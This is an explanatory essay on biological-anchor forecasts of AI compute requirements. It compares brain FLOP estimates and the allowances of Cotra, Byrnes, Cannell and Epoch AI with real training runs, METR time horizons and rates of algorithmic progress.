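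People who call the brain efficient may mean that it needs fewer operations than a machine for the same job, uses less energy for each operation, or learns the job from fewer examples. An old laptop and a new one running the same chess program perform the same operations, though the old one uses more electricity. A program that learned chess from ten million games may take no more steps to choose a move than one that learned from ten thousand. Brain-equivalent compute is a count of operations, so it rises only if machines need more operations for the same job. Needing more examples lengthens training and so raises the total training compute. Using more energy per operation increases the electricity bill but changes neither figure.

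### Cotra's two allowances

Cotra allowed in two places for machines needing more computation than brains. She put the brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s but assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, to account for how sophisticated AI designs seemed in 2020. For the lifetime estimate she used a factor centred on 1,000, which raises the total from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. She wrote that she chose this factor "somewhat arbitrarily", and its central value matters little because her probability distribution around it has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude.

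She gave four reasons for making the second factor so much larger than the first. Two were AI models' need for data and the advantages that babies are born with. The third was that a model that performs ten times as many operations per second usually has about ten times as many adjustable numbers and needs more data to set them, so training it takes about a hundred times as many operations in total. The fourth was that engineered devices compare worse with living ones in the energy needed to make them than in the energy needed to run them, and she thought training was more like making.

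Very little of Cotra's factor of 1,000 is about operations. Her tenfold allowance on the rate increases the total a hundredfold because larger models need more data, which leaves another factor of ten for everything else on the list. The need for data concerns the number of examples. The advantages babies are born with are part of what evolution supplied, and the trial and error needed to replace them is prototyping. Cotra's 1,000 happens to equal the top of the range in the argument that brain-based estimates are too low, and it covers many of the same shortcomings. Multiplying her 10^27 FLOP by 100 to 1,000 for experiments and evolution would therefore count several of them twice.

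### Kidneys, leaves and graphics chips

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, made the comparison between engineered and living devices in a short investigation. By Cotra's summary, he found that human technology is usually one to three orders of magnitude worse than nature in energy use, and three to five orders of magnitude worse in manufacturing cost.

The individual comparisons are rough. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts, and a patient needs it for about ten hours a week, so it averages about 170 watts over the week. A kidney probably uses about half a watt, so the machine uses about 340 times as much power. For manufacturing, Christiano mostly converted an object's price into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour.

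| Engineered device | Natural counterpart | How they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Uses a few hundred times as much power |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Captures light slightly better, but takes about 8,000 times as long to repay the energy used to make it |
| Camera sensor | Eye | About 1,000 times worse for the power it uses |
| V100 graphics chip | Brain | About 30 times worse per joule, and about 100,000 times worse in energy to manufacture |

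In 2026, after Astral Codex Ten published its retrospective on Cotra's forecast, commenter David Schneider-Joseph raised an objection, which the blog reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. He said Cotra had used comparisons like these to judge AI "~2.5 OOM worse" than the brain, give or take one order of magnitude (OOM). He objected that most of the comparisons had little to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020 and would have produced a very similar estimate twenty years earlier or later.

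Two and a half orders of magnitude is a factor of about 300. Cotra applied factors of 10 and 1,000, the lowest values in the ranges she quoted from comparisons of running energy and manufacturing, respectively. A factor of 300 is within the range for running energy and just below the range for manufacturing.

The objection itself is a good one. Kidneys and leaves have not changed, and dialysis machines were not much better evidence about neural networks in 2020 than in 2000. Only the chip comparison would have given a very different answer. In 2000, a Celeron processor performed about 500 million FLOP/s on 20 watts, two million times fewer than a brain performs on the same power if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. By the same calculation, before any adjustments, the V100 was only 300 times worse than the brain. But that improvement came from better hardware, which Cotra's forecast already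 tracked separately through the falling price of a FLOP. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms also improved enormously between 2012 and 2023, and a method that would have given nearly the same answer throughout that period cannot be measuring that improvement.

Except for the camera, which Christiano scored partly on speed and precision, the comparisons measure energy rather than operations. They also concentrate on devices that do an organ's job, and leave out things like calculators, which do arithmetic millions of times faster than people do. A defender of the comparisons could argue that the answer stays the same because engineering may lag behind biology in general, and that this lag should apply to mature AI too. That would be a reasonable guess if the comparisons counted operations.

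### Counting the same inefficiency twice

Epoch AI made a similar adjustment in *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy. To estimate the computation required to run an AI on the hardest tasks that people do, Epoch AI started from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. It raised this by one to two orders of magnitude to 10^24 FLOP a year, reasoning that the brain is "known to be highly efficient". It also allowed for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction, so Carlsmith's figure is well within its range.

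Byrnes had already answered this kind of reasoning in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. Carlsmith converted the brain's spikes into FLOP, the unit for a computer's operations, so his figure already includes whatever efficiency a chip loses by imitating neurons with arithmetic. Adding a further factor for human engineering counts that loss twice.

Byrnes made the point with electricity. Suppose a chip performs 5 billion FLOP per joule. Running 10^15 FLOP/s then takes 200 kilowatts, while a brain takes about 20 watts, so the computer is 10,000 times worse. If someone now added that human devices are generally 1,000 times worse than natural ones, and concluded that the computer needs 200 megawatts, the mistake would be obvious. (Byrnes later noted that his figure for the chip might be well off. A V100 at 50 trillion FLOP/s on 300 watts would bring the 200 kilowatts down to 6. The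 mistake would be the same.)

He is right, at least as far as energy goes. The brain is known to be efficient in that it runs on 20 watts, which is no reason to change a FLOP estimate. There could be other reasons to raise the estimate. Carlsmith may have missed some of what neurons do, or developers may settle for an algorithm that needs more steps than the brain's. But those claims need their own evidence, and *GATE* offers none.

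### Simulating a calculator on a laptop

Byrnes goes further and argues that the brain sets an upper limit on the operations a machine needs. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares two ways of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, in nanoseconds, or it can simulate a pocket calculator transistor by transistor and use that to multiply them, which takes vastly longer. An estimate based on imitating neurons assumes something like the second method, but developers who understood what the neurons were computing could use something like the first.

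Byrnes's biological example is a central pattern generator, a loop of neurons that activity travels around repeatedly, as in the control of walking. A simulation of a simple one might have to track 30 neurons and all their connections, while a programmer who knows that the loop produces a regular rhythm can write a sine function in one line. Brains can't take such shortcuts, since their parts are millions of times slower than a chip's. He thinks the whole cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, exists largely to make up for slow signals.

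He reduced the requirement by a factor of about 100 to account for this, and wrote that he was doing so without justification. He also preferred the low end of Carlsmith's inputs, with at most 10^14 spikes arriving at synapses each second and one FLOP for each spike. He concluded that 10^14 FLOP/s would be more than enough. At the time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a system that matched humans and had existed for five years.

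| Source | FLOP/s to run a human-level system | Multiple of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | At most 10^14 | A tenth or less |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 | 1 |
| Cotra | 10^16 | 10 |
| *GATE*, hardest tasks | 3 × 10^16 | About 30 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | 300 |

Byrnes suspected that the Metaculus forecasters had a different kind of machine in mind. Their question set a lower standard than his, and a very large language model might meet it by using a lot of computation, without using anything like the brain's algorithm.

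If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to imitate the brain's useful activity, some program can do what a person does with that much computing power. But developers may not find that program. They could reach human-level AI another way, refine it for years, and still have a system that needs more operations than a brain. The brain therefore gives an upper limit on the computing power that the best possible program needs. That limit applies to a mature industrial program only if its designers understand the brain or have found a design at least as good.

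Old games consoles help show how much computing power inexact imitation can save. In a later addition to his essay, Byrnes describes an attempt to imitate the Super Nintendo exactly. The console, released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz, but the imitation struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times faster. Imitations that were good enough for playing games ran on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. This supports the view that exact imitation is wasteful, but even the good-enough versions needed a machine about eight times as fast as the original, because they had to run programs written for different hardware. To make a game run on a machine slower than the original, a programmer would have to rewrite the game itself. Doing the same for the brain would require knowing what the brain computes.

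### Idle synapses and too little memory

Graphics chips may also be badly suited to running a brain's algorithm, even if the algorithm were known. Nearly all of the brain's synapses are idle at any moment. A graphics chip gets its speed by multiplying large blocks of numbers together, and it also multiplies the zeros that represent idle synapses unless the program can skip them.

The waste could be large. Suppose a program updates a brain-sized network of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses 100 times a second. It performs 10^16 to 10^17 multiplications each second. If each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spike a second, only one multiplication in 100 to 1,000 involves a spike. This would be a real gap in operations, as big as the one in the argument about experiments and evolution.

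Designers can avoid much of this waste. Cotra expected that a model would need to run through its network only 0.1 to 10 times a second, judging by how fast people speak, read and react. At one pass a second, the same calculation puts the waste at a factor of one to ten. She also pointed to networks that use only a small fraction of their parameters on each pass, so the chip can skip the rest. The factor of 100 to 1,000 applies to simulating spikes on hardware designed for other purposes.

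Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that memory is scarcer than processing speed. He estimated that a single graphics chip from 2021 could perform as many operations a second as a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store the strengths of all the brain's connections. Storing one brain-sized network would therefore take about 1,000 chips. Those chips could run about 1,000 copies of the network at once, because every copy uses the same stored strengths, so each copy would still need only one chip's worth of operations.

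The penalty would be extra energy use. The chips have to fetch the connection strengths from memory, across about 3 centimetres of wire, every time the network updates. A brain doesn't need to move them, because it stores each strength in the synapse that uses it. Cannell estimated that fetching the strengths takes nearly 3,000 joules per update, or 300 kilowatts at 100 updates a second. Sharing each fetch among 1,000 copies would reduce this to about 300 watts per copy, and Cannell estimated total power use at about a kilowatt.

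Cannell believes that the brain is close to the physical limits for a machine of its size and power, and he would probably reject Byrnes's hundredfold saving. He points out that people recognise a complicated scene in a tenth of a second to a second. Neurons take about ten milliseconds per step, so the brain does this in between a dozen and a hundred steps, which leaves few to cut. Artificial networks trained on pictures also tend to develop the same kinds of features as the visual cortex, as one would expect if those features were a good solution. But he thinks there is a strong case that the brain is inefficient at tasks that evolution did not select for, such as multiplying large numbers.

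Even so, his estimate for training is low. He wrote that if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model as a population of 1,000 copies on about 1,000 chips in a month or less, for about $1 million. A thousand copies living for a month have 83 years of experience between them, which at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to:

10^15 FLOP/s × 2.6 × 10^9 seconds = 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP

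This is under three times the lifetime estimate. It assumes that a thousand copies, pooling what they learn in a month, would learn as much as one mind would in 83 years, which nobody has shown for a brain-like algorithm. But a person can evidently think the brain is extremely efficient and still see no need for a large extra factor in FLOP.

### Birds and planes

Kokotajlo compares brains to birds and computers to planes. Birds refuel on seeds, repair their own wings and reproduce, which planes can't match, but airlines don't need them to. A reader commenting on *Brain Efficiency* made a similar point: planes are easily better if what matters is top speed or the time from New York to London. The discussion there also estimated that electricity for a human-level AI would cost about $2,000 a year. That is trivial compared with a salary, so the brain's advantage in energy would not stop anyone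 from building or using such a system.

The energy gap may be smaller than it looks, depending on what one counts. A reader of *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* objected to counting energy lost in the gut against the brain, since nobody counts the inefficiency of solar panels against the processor they power.

Plentiful power makes it easier to pay for extra operations, but it doesn't reduce the number a machine needs. If a machine needed 1,000 times as many operations as a brain, its owner would have to buy 1,000 times as many chips as for a machine that matched the brain, even if electricity were free. The comparison with planes is a reply to the claim that AI is impractical because brains run on 20 watts. It is more convincing for the first few systems than for a billion of them, which at a kilowatt each would use more than a quarter of the electricity that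 the world now generates.

### What a language model uses when it runs

Existing language models give more direct evidence about operations than kidneys do. Running a network takes about two FLOP for each adjustable number it uses, one multiplication and one addition. The largest Qwen3 model uses 22 billion of them per token. People speak about 2.5 words a second, or about 3.3 tokens, so producing text at that speed takes:

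2 × (2.2 × 10^10) × 3.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s

This is about a seven-thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. If the model wrote a thousand tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, it would still use only 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Qwen3 is not a human-level system, and a person who is talking also sees, balances and remembers what happened that morning. A system that did all this might need a far larger network. But the machine seems to need fewer operations than the brain, possibly far fewer, to write fluent prose and answer questions, the tasks on which the two can be compared.

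Chess gives a similar result. Byrnes quotes Christiano's 2018 remark that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess far better than any human. Byrnes checked this by comparing a network that plays at that level, which has under 50 million adjustable numbers, with a honey bee's brain, which has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought that people use their brains more efficiently for science than for chess, though nobody knew how much more. He also thought that a mind only as clever as a crow, but designed for science, might do science better than people.

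Relative to the computing power needed to run it, a machine seems to need far more computation for training than a brain does. Qwen3's training took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to run the finished model at speaking speed for about a million years. By the lifetime estimate, a person's training is equivalent to 32 years of running the brain. Byrnes noticed the same mismatch when he extrapolated from language models to larger systems. He estimated it at about seven orders of magnitude and said he had no great explanation for it.

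Most of the mismatch comes from the number of examples machines need. Cannell estimated that GPT-type models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. The gap is much smaller in some other fields. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for learning board games, reached human champion level at Go after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as Cannell thinks a professional plays in ten years. It did so partly by considering at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a person does. Developers can therefore sometimes use extra operations to reduce the number of examples needed, so an estimate of the computing required will be wrong if it counts only one of the two.

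The evidence gives no good reason to raise the estimate of the machine's speed above 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra's 10^16 is a sensible margin for a system that has to do everything a person does, but her comparisons with kidneys and leaves don't establish it, and results from language models suggest a lower figure. Machines do need more examples to learn from, which could easily raise the total computation by a factor of ten or more. But the argument already includes this increase if its factor for evolution represents the longer training of a machine that learns less well than a newborn.

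## The predicted totals compared with real training runs

If developers train a worse learner for longer, their experiments will probably grow in proportion, so the factor of ten for experiments should be multiplied by the factor of ten to a hundred for evolution. If they search for a better learner instead, the factor for experiments may already include the computing power used for the search.

The table starts from the lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP and assumes that ordinary experiments take nine times as much computation as the final run.

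| How developers make up for evolution | Final run | All development |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a better learner as part of their ordinary experiments | 10^24 | 10^25 to 10^26 |
| Search for a better learner on top of their ordinary experiments | 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| Train a worse learner for longer | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^26 to 10^27 |

In the top row, the total equals the larger factor, because that factor includes the smaller one. In the middle row, one lifetime for the final run, nine for ordinary experiments and 9 to 99 for the search add up to 19 to 109 lifetimes. Only the bottom row gives the full increase of 100 to 1,000 times. AI companies seem closest to the bottom row, since they train for many lifetimes and experiment heavily. But many of their experiments are already searches for better learning methods, so there is no reason to add more computing for the search.

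The total therefore lies between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, and the final run accounts for 10^24 to 10^26 of that. Outsiders can usually estimate only the final run, so its range is the one to compare with real systems.

### Training runs since GPT-3

If a developer publishes the size of a network and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can calculate the training compute. Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 780 billion tokens:

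6 × (5.4 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^11) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Without published figures, researchers have to guess how many chips the developer used, for how long and how efficiently. Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5 give a total of 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips achieved 15% to 35% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. The table's figures for the other OpenAI models and for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are also Epoch AI's estimates.

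| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Multiple of the lifetime estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 | 400 to 500 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 | 50 to 500 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 50 |
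| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 100 |

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that such estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, which is more than the factor for experiments. She adds that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate. Grok 4 may therefore no longer be the largest run, although nobody outside the companies has a firm figure for a larger one.

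Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation its models take, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less, and that these included models that advanced the state of the art. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the initial training on text, as backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, guessed that one model, Claude Fable 5.0, took more, about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

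If experiments use nine-tenths of the computation, a final run of 10^24 FLOP implies a development total of 10^25, and so on up the scale:

| Development total | Final run it implies | First known run of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10^24 | PaLM, 2022 |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | GPT-4, 2023 |
| 10^27 | 10^26 | Grok 3, 2025 |

OpenAI's spending provides a rough check on the last row. The company spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, which bought between 9 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^27 FLOP at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and the same chip speeds. Wasted chip time and spending on video models lowered the useful total, but OpenAI probably still came close to 10^27 FLOP that year.

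Developers have therefore reached every total in the range if experiments are counted. No single training run has reached 10^27 FLOP, but one may soon. Nesov guessed that a model Anthropic has put off training until January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

### What the systems can do

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

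chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time the expert needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In METR's early measurements, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes. By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software. The earlier and later figures come from different task sets, so comparing them gives only an approximate measure of growth.

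A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily be trusted with three days' work. If b is 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take about five hours. Forecasters at the AI Futures team guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own improvement, according to Scott Alexander's February 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective on Cotra's forecast. At the present rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to 170 hours, or one working month, in about ten months.

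The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that people were paid to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice that of the next models in its comparison. A system that falls short of the professional on more than half of these projects cannot yet do nearly all the intellectual work people do. But its score is about sixteen times the best score from about a year earlier, so the shortfall may not last much longer.

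Models are weakest on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This method is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction.

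### What passing the lifetime estimate shows

Training PaLM in 2022 took more than twice the lifetime estimate of 10^24 FLOP, and the model was still far below human level, so that estimate was too low for the methods of that time. This is evidence against forecasts that used the lifetime estimate alone.

PaLM could have fallen short of human level for several reasons, and the result does not show which. Developers may still have had many experiments to do, they may have had a poor substitute for a newborn's brain and needed to train it for longer, or the estimate of the brain's speed may have been too low. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range for spike-counting models, the lifetime estimate rises to 10^26 FLOP. No known training run reached that total before 2025, so no extra factor would be needed to explain why PaLM fell short. The training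 material could also have been the problem, since PaLM learned from text and never had to act on anything.

These explanations imply different ways to improve models. If models needed longer training, the same methods should give better results as runs get larger. GPT-4 is consistent with this, since it used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3 and was far more capable, although OpenAI had also improved its methods. If models needed better methods, later ones should improve without larger runs. GPT-5 used perhaps a quarter as much training compute as GPT-4.5 and was better at most difficult work, and some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the state of the art with less than 10^26 FLOP. The evidence therefore supports both explanations to some degree, but it isn't enough to determine how much of a hundredfold or thousandfold shortfall is due to each.

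*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* points out that artificial networks trained with roughly a human lifetime's computation already capture much of human ability, though not all. Cotra's range reached 10^41 FLOP, and her calculations didn't rule out that a run of 10^25 FLOP would produce a system no more capable than a worm. Judged against that range, the lifetime estimate was a fairly good guide to when AI would become useful, but a worse guide to when it would do nearly everything a person can.

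Training runs have now reached the raised totals without producing human-level AI, so those totals are also wrong if they are taken to mean that 10^27 FLOP is enough. They are more plausible as rough estimates of how much computation development takes, because the systems of 2025 and 2026 are much closer to human level than PaLM was, and developers need time to use the computing power they have.

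### A data centre measured in brains

The estimate for running a mind has to be judged differently. A single large AI chip could perform 10^15 FLOP/s by 2022, and the Fugaku supercomputer reached 4 × 10^17 in 2020, which is within the raised range of 10^17 to 10^18. The absence of human-level AI in those years does not count against either figure, because nobody had a human-level program to run.

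Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. Suppose that each chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws 1.8 kilowatts and has a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about right for Nvidia's GB200 systems:

946,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.8 kilowatts per chip ≈ 530,000 chips

530,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s

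At 15% to 35% of that peak, the data centre performs 2 × 10^20 to 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

| FLOP/s needed per mind | Minds the data centre could run |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 200,000 to 460,000 |
| 10^17 | 2,000 to 4,600 |
| 10^18 | 200 to 460 |

If the brain estimate were a thousand times too low, the data centre could therefore still run human-level systems, but their number would fall from the population of a city to the staff of a small company. Memory could also limit the number. If each chip has about 190 gigabytes, the data centre has about 10^17 bytes, enough to store the connection strengths of 100 to 1,000 different brains at one byte per synapse. It could run more minds only if many were copies sharing the same connection strengths.

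The same machine would take about 35 minutes to an hour and a half to perform a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP, and 25 to 58 days to perform 10^27.

FLOP/s may understate how fast the capacity to run AI is growing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which its raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes partly from changes that FLOP/s does not measure, such as faster memory. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, less than two years of growth would offset a tenfold increase in the computing power needed per mind.

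### How fast better methods close a gap

A requirement in FLOP is fixed only for a given set of methods. If algorithmic progress makes training a times more efficient each year, a requirement of R FLOP falls to R / a^n after n years. Meanwhile the computing power of the largest runs is rising. Forecasters multiply the two rates to get the growth of effective compute, which is what a run would have needed with the methods of some earlier year. The time it takes to close a gap is then

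years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth)

Alexander took the real growth rates from a report card that John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, had written on an updated version of Cotra's model. Cotra and that update had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold, because physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. (The two figures of 3.6 are a coincidence. One is a forecast for the combined rate, the other a measurement of physical compute alone.)

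| What grows | Yearly growth | Years to close a tenfold gap | Years to close a thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, as Cotra assumed | 1.3 | 8.8 | 26 |
| Algorithms, as measured | 3.0 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Effective compute, as forecast | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Effective compute, as measured | 10.7 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

At the measured growth rate, human-level AI would arrive only about three years later if the brain estimate were a thousand times too low. At Grace's rate of tenfold growth every four years, the same error would delay it by twelve years. From 2020 to 2025, the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 230, so the mistake about growth affected the forecast more than a hundredfold mistake about the brain would have.

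Cotra, who said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model, relied mostly on a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computation needed to match a 2012 network called AlexNet by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because a transformative system would be harder to improve than performance on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that apparent progress varies by a factor of ten depending on the task. It is slow on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, because researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

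Chess has the same complication. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer championship, with a program from about twenty years later. With the later software, a team could have won in 1995 on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget, a gain of only 1.2-fold a year. Later hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But almost no amount of extra hardware would have made the old program as strong as a 2015 one, so software looks far more important when the standard is 2015-level play. Nobody has reached human-level AI, which makes the faster rates of software progress more relevant to it but also harder to measure.

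A single yearly rate also ignores that some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Part of the threefold yearly gain may therefore depend on runs continuing to grow. If they stopped growing, closing a thousandfold gap with better algorithms alone would probably take longer than 6.3 years.

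AI systems may also be speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. If effective compute now grew as much in six months as it used to in a year, a thousandfold gap would close in about a year and a half. METR measured capabilities rather than effective compute, so this calculation only indicates what such a speed-up could do.

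If the factor for evolution represents longer training, it should come with a date, because it shrinks as algorithms improve. If they keep improving threefold each year, a learner that needs 100 times as much computation as a child one year will need about 33 times as much the next. The lifetime estimate does not shrink in this way, because it describes the brain's own method of learning. Nobody knows whether the improvement will stop once machines learn as efficiently as children.

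### Whether biological totals bear on AI at all

Yudkowsky objects to using estimates of computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they have little idea of the other two, and not knowing any one of the three is enough to make the predicted date unreliable. He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were certainly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end without knowing the current minimum.

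On this view, adding factors for experiments and evolution doesn't fix the brain estimate, because the brain's computing power was never evidence of how much AI needs. Brains also run on 20 watts, and nobody expects a computer to become intelligent when it reaches 20 watts. Yudkowsky is confident that people who really understood minds could build one that used fewer operations per second than a brain usefully performs. One of his reasons is that a chip can do a billion consecutive steps per second, while a neuron can do at most a few hundred. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse is often impossible.

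Carl Shulman replied in the same discussion that computing power deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. It has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour that goes into AI has grown by only a few. In experiments with old and new software, hardware also tends to account for more of the progress. Shulman used biological totals mainly as bounds. Evolution's total rules out most extremely high requirements, once a forecaster has allowed for the chance that evolution was lucky, and engineers' advantages over evolution lower the plausible maximum further. As a lower bound, a mind is unlikely to need less computing power than an insect's brain. Shulman also thought that Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec, who had expected human-level AI to take far more computation than a single lifetime's training.

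Even bounds this wide can be used to estimate timing. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 had spread the probability evenly over the roughly 17.5 orders of magnitude between GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP and evolution's 10^41, with the requirement measured for 2020 methods. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it crosses about one order of magnitude a year, so the chance of reaching the requirement is about 6% in each year. At 3.6-fold growth, it is about 3%. Growth this fast cannot last indefinitely, which is a reason to expect human-level AI either during the fast period or much later.

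Kosoy was not persuaded that the history supports this. The number of researchers may have grown slowly, but their knowledge also grew, and she asked whether the search methods of old chess programs could match DeepMind's AlphaGo, or old chatbots match GPT-3, on any realistic amount of hardware. Mark Xu, another participant, suggested that each method works well within a certain range of computing power, and that researchers tend to find the next method soon after hardware exceeds that range. This would explain why progress follows hardware even though hardware alone is not enough. Kosoy found it suspicious that performance should rise smoothly across such different methods. Performance has risen fairly smoothly since 2020, but only one family of methods was in use throughout that period, and a brain-like algorithm might not fit the same curve.

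In his retrospective, Alexander concludes that the evidence so far supports Shulman. Cotra had given a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, but when Crox put the measured growth rates into the updated model, the date became 2030. According to Alexander, the wide range of Cotra's biological totals hardly mattered because the highest and lowest cancel out. Using only the total for a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours to days barely changes the forecast.

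A critic who replied to Alexander in 2026 found that cancellation alarming. An economist might forecast growth of 2.5%, with a small chance that the world ends and a small chance of limitless alien technology. Those extremes would balance, but they would also be a reason to distrust the reasoning behind the forecast. Errors in a rough estimate do tend to offset each other when each input is wrong by a factor of two, so five such inputs give a combined error of about a factor of 4.7. But this doesn't help when one input has nothing to do with the question, which the critic thought was true of the worms.

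The critic also disputes Alexander's view that no change of method has upset the forecast. Since 2024, developers have improved models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which shifts computation from training models to running them. GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, a much smaller increase than is usual between generations. The critic considered this the kind of unplanned shift that Yudkowsky had predicted. A reader of the reply answered that longer reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it gives a one-off gain and does not change the long-run trend.

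The critic is right that a balanced average doesn't show that its parts are sound, and the 2030 date doesn't show this either. Crox's calculation tests how well the model handles growth, but it still takes the amount of computation that human-level AI needs from the same biological totals. Only a system that reaches human level can show whether those totals were close.
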